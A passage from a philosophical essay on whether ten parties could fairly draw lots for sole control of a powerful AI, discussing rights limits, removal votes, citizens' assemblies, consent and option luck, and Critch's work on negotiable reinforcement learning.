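To make the result of the draw more acceptable, the parties might first give everyone certain rights and have the AI refuse any order that violates them. Nobody could order it to imprison a critic, for example, or to move people off their land. Like the guaranteed floor, this would protect people from the worst outcomes.

It would answer much of Pettit's objection, provided the controller could neither change the list of rights nor decide what it means. If the controller could reinterpret "imprison", the others would still depend on the controller's goodwill. Viehoff allows that people can remain one another's equals while submitting their disputes to an impartial arbitrator, because the arbitrator is not a party to the relationship. An AI that enforced fixed rights might count as such an arbitrator, but it is harder to regard as impartial if it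 takes orders from one of the parties about everything else.

Rights do much less to address inequality. Viehoff describes a marriage in which both partners have the same rights and care about each other equally, but one has far more money and power and so makes most of the decisions. The partners are not equals, and neither would the ten parties be if one of them decided everything that the rights left open. A draw limited by rights is not quite a draw for sole control, since the winner cannot overrule those rights, but it is close to one if there are few of them.

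Another possibility is to let the parties remove the controller and draw again. The protection this gives them depends on how many votes removal requires. Suppose that all ten parties enter a new draw after each removal, that the process of removal causes no losses, and that each party values control in proportion to its share. Each party can then expect, on average, a tenth of control from the next draw, so it will vote for removal unless the controller gives it at least that much. If removal requires six of the ten votes, the controller can prevent it by giving four other parties a tenth each, which lets it keep 60 per cent and give the remaining five nothing.

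| Votes needed for removal | Controller keeps | Parties that get a tenth each | Parties that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 60% | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 8 |

If any party can remove the controller alone, the result is the equal split that the parties could have chosen at the outset. If removal is extremely difficult, the draw decides nearly everything. Removal by simple majority protects only the parties whose support the controller needs. It therefore meets both objections for some of the losers, because their relation to the controller becomes more like that of voters to a representative and they have a check on the controller's power. A party whose support is never needed has neither. In any case, the draw no longer awards sole control, because the controller holds office only while enough of the others allow it.

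These figures assume that a vote to remove the controller would work. A controller with a powerful AI could find out how each party meant to vote and threaten the undecided ones, or ignore the result. The parties would have to build the AI to stop obeying the controller as soon as a removal vote passed, and make sure the controller could not change this.

The parties could instead choose the members of a large assembly by lot and let it direct the AI. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, has no active project on AI but argues that ordinary people selected by lot should help shape how societies develop and use it. It cites an OECD count of almost 600 citizens' assemblies on public decisions by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to urban planning. It also recommends rotating the members.

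An assembly answers the relational objection fairly well, because no single member has much power and members return to living under other people's decisions when their terms end. Chance decides who attends but hardly affects which aims win, so an assembly is not a lottery over sole control. A faction that makes up 45 per cent of the population has a 45 per cent chance of winning a draw for sole control, but only about a 4 per cent chance of getting a majority in an assembly of 300.

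For the same reason, the assembly gives up what Saunders likes about random ballots, which is that a permanent minority sometimes gets its way. A permanent minority of 10 per cent would have about thirty seats and could lose every vote. If the assembly had unlimited power over the AI, it could also dominate everyone outside it, so it too would need limits, such as fixed rights or a public vote on its most important decisions.

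Sampling is easy to get wrong, too. Elster describes how officials in Atlantic City chose jurors from a list of about 180,000 names when only about 130,000 people were eligible, which gave many people two chances of being chosen. They also sorted the names by the fifth letter of the surname, which filled some panels with people whose names were alike. A court ruled that this violated a defendant's right to a jury from a representative cross section of the community.

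### If someone must rule

Defenders of the draw can accept most of these objections and still argue that the parties have no better option. Perhaps the parties cannot share the AI, and the realistic alternatives are racing to build it first or seizing it by force. All three leave one party in control, but the draw seems the least objectionable.

Some of the reasons for thinking so are good. A race rewards parties that skip safety tests, and a seizure rewards those willing to use violence. Suppose one of the ten is ruthless enough to have a 40 per cent chance of winning a race. In a draw its chance is 10 per cent. Elster notes that lotteries can also prevent waste, because people have no reason to spend resources competing for something that chance will settle. And the winner of a draw would find it hard to claim a right to rule. Estlund asks experts who think their knowledge entitles them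 to power, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The winner of a draw would have an even weaker claim than the experts, because winning is no evidence of knowledge.

The members of Viehoff's tribe can live under rules that one of them negotiated without becoming her inferiors, because they had an urgent problem and no better way to solve it. If a single controller were the only way to avoid a catastrophe, a draw might be justifiable to everyone in the same way. The relational objection would then be weaker than it is against a conqueror. Pettit's objection would be just as strong, since an unchecked ruler can do the same things whether she won a lottery or a war.

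But parties that could hold a draw would probably have a better option. As Elster points out, somebody first has to decide to use a lottery, and that decision is not random. Someone also has to make the losers accept the result, including any that could have won the race. If the ten parties, or some outside body, are strong enough to make the leading party hand over the AI to whoever draws the winning ticket, they are probably strong enough to insist on limits before the handover, such as fixed rights, a short term or a way to remove the controller.

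A defender could reply that enforcing one handover is easier than enforcing limits forever, especially against a controller who grows stronger every year. That may be true when the limits depend on the other parties' strength, but less so when the AI itself enforces them. The case for drawing lots for unlimited control therefore applies only when the parties can make the strongest party give up the AI but cannot build an AI that follows rules they agree on. In that situation, they could not count on the AI to obey the winner either.

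## A signed agreement to accept the result: consent, chosen risk and the loser's complaint

The parties could answer many objections to a single controller by pointing out that they had all asked for one. Suppose all ten sign an agreement to draw lots for sole control of the AI and to accept the result. The official runs the draw honestly, and party 7 wins. The other nine get nothing, but they have no obvious grounds for complaint.

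The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a distinction that helps to state the case against them. *Option luck* is luck in "deliberate and calculated gambles", where people take a risk that they should have anticipated and could have declined. *Brute luck* is luck in all other risks. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen illustrates the difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has good option luck, while someone who suddenly goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck. The argument against the losers is then:

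1. Every party knew the odds and could have declined to sign.
2. Losing was therefore bad option luck.
3. Inequalities that result from option luck are not unjust.
4. So the nine losers have no complaint of injustice.

Dworkin defends the third step by saying that people should accept the sacrifices that come with the life they choose. Someone who chooses a safe life gives up the gains that tempt other people to gamble. A party that wanted safety could have held out for a guaranteed tenth of control, but it would have had no chance of full control.

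*Egalitarianism, option luck* quotes another of Dworkin's reasons, which is that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who like gambling, including those who go on to lose, could not live as they prefer. The same paper considers taxing everyone who takes a certain risk to compensate the unlucky. This seems fairly reasonable for mountaineering, but it would amount to a ban on small bets. The AI draw is more like mountaineering. People climb for the sake of climbing, and they can still do that with insurance. Similarly, the winner of the draw can still direct the AI after paying the losers an income.

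### Could the parties have declined?

A person can know the risks and make a choice, yet still suffer brute luck rather than option luck. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, imagines two travellers in a storm who can stop or go on, and who know that lightning is equally likely to strike them either way. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. The choice made no difference to the risk, so the victim's bad luck is brute luck.

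Lippert-Rasmussen discusses a farmer who must choose between a 75 per cent risk of losing a crop to cold and a 70 per cent risk of losing it to flooding. He considers the loss mostly brute luck, because the farmer could do so little to avoid it. A party that expects somebody to seize the AI if it refuses to sign is in much the same position. If it has an 8 per cent chance of ending up in control without the agreement and a 10 per cent chance with it, signing lowers its chance of losing only from 92 to 90 per cent. Its loss would be a much clearer case of option luck if refusing to sign would have given it a secure tenth of control.

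There is no agreed way to measure the cases in between, and Vallentyne doubts that anyone has a good one. He points out that a choice between a 50 per cent chance and a 50.00001 per cent chance should not turn the whole result into option luck. The alternative must also be reasonable. People could lower their risk from lightning by lying on the ground all day, but nobody should hold it against them if they don't. A party that can refuse only by letting its people starve has no reasonable alternative either.

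A party's earlier choices also affect the strength of its complaint. If I borrow from a loan shark and cannot repay, I may be unable to prevent the beating, but I could have avoided the loan. Similarly, a party that helped start a race for the AI has less reason to complain that it had no choice but to sign because of the race.

### What the parties knew

Vallentyne also describes two people who face the same two options and reasonably believe that each is worth 60. In fact, one is worth 100 and the other nothing. Smith happens to pick the first and Jones the second. Jones could have avoided getting nothing by picking the first option, but had no way of knowing that. Vallentyne suggests treating Smith's surplus of 40 and Jones's shortfall of 60 as brute luck. Equalising these would leave each with 50.

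The ten parties can know the exact odds of their draw and still misjudge the prize. They might expect the winner to gain a large commercial lead, then discover that the AI lets the winner overrule every government. If they could not reasonably have foreseen this, the draw was still random, but by signing the agreement the losers accepted only the risk of falling behind commercially, not the risk of losing their independence.

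### Signing from a weak position

An agreement can give everyone the same odds even though some parties needed the agreement far more than others. One party may be able to wait for years while another urgently needs medicines that only the AI can develop, yet each signs for one ticket in the lottery. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that inequalities between people who are responsible for their choices may still be unjust if some had much better options than others.

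His encyclopedia entry gives two more cases that are awkward for Dworkin. In the first, a person who is already badly off enters a burning house to save someone, as morality requires, and suffers burns that are expensive to treat. The rescuer took a known risk, but the extra inequality still seems in some way unjust. In the second, two people can each cooperate or exploit the other. One knows the risk but cooperates because she does not want to exploit anybody, and the other takes advantage of her. Her loss also counts as option luck by Dworkin's definition.

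A party might sign for similar reasons. Suppose it could do well in a race but thinks racing would endanger everyone, so it accepts a one-in-ten chance in the draw instead. If a more reckless party wins, "you could have refused" is a poor reply to the party that signed, because refusing would have meant doing something it rightly believed was wrong.

### A wager for slavery

Suppose Carl and Dora satisfy all these conditions. They are equally rich, know what they are doing and could decline without hardship. Instead they toss a coin to decide which of them will become the other's slave, and Dora loses.

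Few people would think that Carl may now force her to work. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's freedom does not include the right to give it up for good. Someone who loses money in a bet can still earn more, make new agreements and refuse bad ones, but Dora has staked her ability to do any of these things. She also cannot change her mind, even if she later has good reasons that neither of them foresaw.

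One could object that this is paternalistic, and that if Dora wanted an even chance of owning Carl badly enough to risk her own freedom, perhaps we should respect her choice. But refusing to enforce the wager only stops Carl from using force once Dora wants to stop. People would still be free to serve each other voluntarily, and we could even hold that Dora owes Carl some money for breaking her word.

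Vallentyne is unusually tolerant of unequal results. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that if equal opportunity at the start of life were enough, a caste system would be just, provided a fair lottery assigned babies to castes. Vallentyne accepts that such a system could be just in principle, though he admits that Barry's view fits common sense better. But he assumes that members of every caste have the same rights against interference, such as a right over their own bodies, and says that any system without these rights is unjust.

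A draw for sole control fails that condition if the winner can overrule everybody, because the losers then keep their rights only as long as the winner allows it. This is domination, and it is close to what Dora staked. If the parties first put basic rights beyond the winner's reach, the draw looks more like Barry's caste lottery, except that the parties chose it. In that case, their consent can do much more to justify the result.

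### Is chosen inequality always just?

Even if the agreement meets every condition so far, we can still question the third step of the argument, that inequalities from option luck are not unjust.

Vallentyne doubts that people must live with whatever a gamble would yield if nobody interfered. He imagines people who can stay at home and get 7 units of water, or explore, with an 80 per cent chance of finding 10 and a 20 per cent chance of finding nothing. Exploring gives 8 on average, but they dislike risk, so everyone stays at home. The government then announces that it will tax each successful explorer 2 units and give each unsuccessful one 8. Everyone explores and gets 8. The scheme compensates bad option luck, yet it wrongs nobody, because people knew the rules before they chose.

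The guaranteed floor discussed earlier could work in the same way. The parties can attach it, or any other compensation, to the draw without cheating the winner. Vallentyne is much less willing to change the rules afterwards. He thinks people's rewards should follow the public rules in force when they chose, apart from adjustments for inequalities they did not choose or for earlier wrongs. Nine losers who had signed a fair agreement without a floor would therefore struggle to justify demanding one as compensation for losing.

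Other egalitarians would support the losers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Fleurbaey thinks justice requires us to help a motorcyclist who knowingly rode without a helmet and was badly hurt. On this view, people should not fall below a certain level, even through their own gambles. "All-luck egalitarians" consider unequal option luck as unjust as unequal brute luck. Parties 3 and 7 signed the same document and took the same risk, and they are responsible for entering the draw but not for which ticket came out.

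Lippert-Rasmussen points out that we can accept this without wanting to reverse the result. It might have been more just if nobody had gambled, but now that they have, it might still be better to let the winner keep the prize. He also cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who distinguishes a just state of affairs from a *legitimate* one, against which nobody has a just grievance. A result can be legitimate without being just, so the losers might have no right to complain even though the inequality remains regrettable as a matter of justice. I find this more convincing than Dworkin's view, because a signature changes what people can demand of one another but does not make one party deserve more than the rest.

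### Permission, obligation and complaint

Consent might have three separate effects. It might make it permissible to hold the draw and hand over the AI, it might oblige the losers to comply, and it might remove their reason to complain.

An agreement often has some of these effects without the others. A patient's consent makes an operation permissible, but she can still change her mind on the way to the hospital. A country that signs a harsh peace treaty under threat may have to comply, because breaking it would restart the war, and still have a complaint against the country that threatened it. The table gives the verdicts that seem most plausible to me on four agreements.

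| Agreement | May the winner act on it? | Must the loser comply? | Can the loser still complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A money bet between equals | Yes | Yes | No |
| A treaty signed under threat | Perhaps, to keep the peace | Perhaps, for the same reason | Yes |
| Carl and Dora's wager | No | No | Not about the coin toss, but about any attempt to enslave her |
| An AI draw with protected rights and a real alternative | Probably | Yes, in handing over the AI | Not about losing, but about abuses that follow |

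The losers in the last case are obliged to honour the result partly because the other parties risked their own claims, and did so because everyone had promised to honour it. The losers would have expected the same if they had won. This gives them a good reason not to sabotage the handover, but a weaker reason to obey every order the winner gives for the next fifty years, because the parties agreed only on how to choose a controller.

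### What to tell the losers

Without a signed agreement, the result needs another justification. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, considers an official who must give a good to one of two claimants without their prior consent. He argues that equal prior chances are not enough, and that the official should also be able to tell the loser truthfully, "you could easily have won".

"Easily" here does not mean "with high probability". It means that a small change in how the draw went would have reversed the result while leaving the loser much the same person. Spiekermann compares several lotteries in which the official and both claimants would put the odds at one half:

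- **A coin toss.** The slightest difference in the throw could have made the loser win.
- **Dates of conception.** The good goes to whichever claimant's conception fell on an even date. For the result to be different, different sperm would almost certainly have had to fertilise the eggs, so the actual loser would never have existed.
- **Old university numbers.** The official looks up the random numbers that decided, when the claimants applied to university decades ago, where each of them would study. With a lower number, the loser would have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person.

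In the second and third cases, the chance is only *epistemic*, meaning it reflects what people don't know. The result already exists and somebody could look it up. Before a coin toss there is also an *objective* chance, which Spiekermann defines by the best evidence that anyone has or could get. He thinks a lottery with an objective chance shows more respect for losers as the people they actually are. It also spares them the discovery that their hopes were empty from the start.

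The official should also avoid giving one claimant a weaker reason than the other. Suppose the good goes to Y if Y was conceived on an even date, and otherwise to Z. If Z loses, Z could have won without being any different, but if Y loses, Y could not have won, because conception on another date would have produced a different person.

This goes against Elster and others, who hold that one random event anywhere in the chain is enough. I think Spiekermann is right that the old university numbers are a worse way to decide, but the difference seems modest. The official could repair that lottery by tossing a coin to decide whether the higher or lower number wins. This only gives the loser a better explanation, not a share of the good.

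One might object that if physical laws determine everything, no loser could ever have won. Spiekermann replies that no human observer could predict a well-made coin toss, even with the best instruments, whereas a test could reveal a date of conception. He adds that quantum devices would make the best lotteries. Parties would have a practical reason to use a quantum device if they suspected that one of them had an AI that could predict or influence an ordinary draw.

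### Prospects or outcomes?

Spiekermann's argument is part of a dispute among *contractualists*, who judge a policy by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. They compare individual complaints and try to minimise the strongest, so they do not let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. *Ex ante* contractualists measure a complaint by a person's prospects before the policy takes effect, while *ex post* contractualists measure it by what happens to the person.

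The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example about a million children who will all die without a vaccine. Spiekermann describes these options:

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe | Every child survives with one leg permanently paralysed |
| Random victims | Each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and the others are healthy |
| Known victims | 1,000 identified children die because of their genes, and the others are healthy |
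| Unknown victims | The same as the last option, but nobody has time to find out which children will die |

Frick would choose the vaccine with random victims over the safe one, because a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health is a better prospect for every child. His critics reply that about 1,000 children will die whether the victims are random or known in advance, so his choice is hardly different from sacrificing 1,000 known children, which most people consider wrong. Frick can answer that known victims have a much stronger complaint because they never had a good prospect.

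Frick and Spiekermann disagree about the unknown victims. Frick sees no relevant difference between them and the random victims, since every parent has the same evidence in both cases. He argues that nobody would have good reason to refuse to swap a ticket in a truly random lottery for an equally promising scratch card plus a little cash, even though the card's result is already fixed. Spiekermann answers that the buyer of a losing scratch card could easily have picked another one, while a child with the fatal genes could never have been among the winners. To show more clearly why an explanation is needed, he supposes that the victims survive in chronic pain and later ask why this happened to them. But he does not let losers veto a policy just because they lost, since almost any risky policy would then be impermissible.

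The dispute over the AI has a complication that the vaccine example lacks. Let full control be worth 1 to a party, no control be worth 0, and a guaranteed tenth be worth *v*. Before the draw, each party can expect 0.1 from the draw and *v* from the split, so it has a complaint against the draw if *v* is more than 0.1. After the draw, each loser can complain of having missed *v*, but the winner can reply that it would have received 1 − *v* less under the split. If we compare these complaints only by size, the loser's is stronger only if *v* is more than 0.5.

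The first tenth of control would then have to matter more than the other nine tenths together, and it might if it includes authority over one's own life. If it does not, judging by outcomes could favour the winner, unless complaints from whoever is worst off count for more. This problem does not arise with the vaccine, because losing one's life is so much worse than losing the use of a leg.

### People who never signed

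The ten signatures also leave out nearly everyone the AI would affect, including children, people not yet born, states outside the ten and, if they have interests, AI systems. For all of them, the result is brute luck. The Risk Compensation Principle gives them a claim to compensation for the risk, but that does not mean they agreed to the risk.

When a country signs the agreement, some of its citizens may not have consented. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *My Choice, Our Choice* that luck egalitarians can sometimes accept a disadvantage because a group brought it on itself, even though no member is worse off through his or her own choice. Suppose a country votes by a wide margin to join the draw. Each voter can truthfully say that the country would have joined without his or her vote, but they can hardly all disown the result. This argument may justify holding the voters to the result, but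 it is much harder to apply to a six-year-old, or to the subjects of a dictator who signed without asking them.

People born after the draw are in a worse position than other non-signatories, because they never had a chance. Vallentyne assesses people's opportunities from the time they first acquire moral standing, perhaps when they become sentient. If something bad is already certain to happen to them at that point, he thinks justice requires as much compensation as if it had already happened. A fair draw would not have given a child born under party 7's rule the same prospects as everybody else.

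Defenders of the draw might say that these people would have agreed if somebody had asked them. We do sometimes rely on such *hypothetical consent*. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient cannot answer, waiting would be fatal, and the operation is for the patient's own good. But hypothetical consent at most makes the operation permissible. The patient has not promised anything and can complain if it was a mistake.

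The surgeon's reasons apply unevenly to the AI:

- Other states can answer for themselves, so guessing at their consent is no substitute for asking.
- Children have guardians, but a guardian's authority is limited. A parent may consent to an operation for a child but may not enter the child in Carl and Dora's wager.
- Future people cannot answer, but the parties can often leave decisions open for them. An irreversible draw removes that possibility.
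- An AI system might be able to answer, but its developers have trained it, so its agreement may show only what they trained it to say.

Hypothetical consent also depends on which options we imagine people choosing between. People who would prefer a fair draw to a war might well prefer shared control to either. Their imagined consent to the draw means little if the organisers leave out the best alternatives.

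### Two parties that both expect to win

A different problem arises when everyone signs because they disagree about who is likely to win. Suppose two parties propose to decide who controls the AI by a test, such as which of them forecasts some future event more accurately. Each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so both sign gladly, although one of them is certain to get nothing.

Critch (2017) analyses a small version of this case in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20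 they would get by sharing. A fair coin toss for the cake would be worth only 15 to each.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about probabilities, and an AI that follows it gives each person's utility a fixed weight. Critch proves that a different rule is needed when they disagree. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, each judging by its own beliefs. For two parties, any such policy must, after a series of observations *o*, choose the action that maximises

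w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the parties' starting weights. P₁(o) is the probability party 1 originally assigned to the AI's observations, given the AI's actions, and E₁[U₁] is party 1's expected utility under its own updated beliefs. The AI therefore gives more and more weight to the aims of whichever party better predicted the AI's observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's rule.

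If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and sharing scores 20, so Alice gets the cake. If each had been only 60 per cent confident, giving Alice everything would have scored 18, and the robot would have shared the cake. But mild disagreements add up. After two independent observations that both matched Alice's prediction, the ratio would be 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69 to 31, and giving her everything would score about 20.8, slightly more than sharing. After ten such observations, her weight would be nearly 58 times Bob's.

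Critch wants to make shared AI more attractive than a race to build separate systems, and parties that ignore their disagreements pass up agreements that both would prefer. But he does not present Pareto optimality as sufficient, and an AI that serves only party 1 is also Pareto optimal. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Critch notes that they may have reasons to misreport those beliefs.

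The cake bet seems to add value only because Alice's and Bob's forecasts conflict. Sharing gives them 20 each, 40 in total, while the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing. At any single probability *p* that the cake looks red, the bet is worth 30*p* to Alice and 30(1 − *p*) to Bob. For both to do at least as well as by sharing, *p* would have to be at least ⅔ and at most ⅓, which is impossible.

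The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. People support the same option for incompatible reasons, and their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. Mongin and Pivato explain that this is a reason to doubt ex ante Pareto, the principle that society should follow unanimous preferences between prospects. An official must take people's aims as given, but can question their estimates of probability.

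One proposed remedy, by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, is to follow unanimous preferences only when they concern events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The ten-party draw meets this condition, since everybody puts their own chance at one in ten, but the two-party forecasting test does not, because the parties disagree about the probabilities.

Agreement about probabilities does not fully solve the problem. Mongin and Pivato give an example with three possible states of the world, whose probabilities are 49, 2 and 49 per cent. A plan works in the first and third states and fails in the second. One person privately learns that the third state is impossible, and another learns that the first is. Each now gives the plan a 96 per cent chance of working. If they shared what they knew, they would see that only the second state is possible, so the plan must fail. Parties should therefore compare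 their evidence before they sign, though rivals may be reluctant to reveal it.

A loser of the forecasting test signed freely and knew that it could lose, so Dworkin would probably count the result as option luck. But its signature is weaker evidence that it accepted losing than a signature for the ten-party draw. Losers of the draw accepted a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing, while the loser of the test accepted what it thought was a 10 per cent chance and signed because it expected the other side to lose. If the deciding facts were already fixed, for instance in a sealed file of results, Spiekermann's explanation would not apply either, because nobody could truthfully say that the loser could easily have won.

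If the parties value control as Alice and Bob value cake, they could check their agreement by asking whether each would still sign at even odds. Neither would, because each would expect only 15, less than the 20 from sharing. The agreement may also be hard to enforce. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Both parties were willing to sign when they expected 27, but the loser must keep honouring the agreement after it has become worthless to them.
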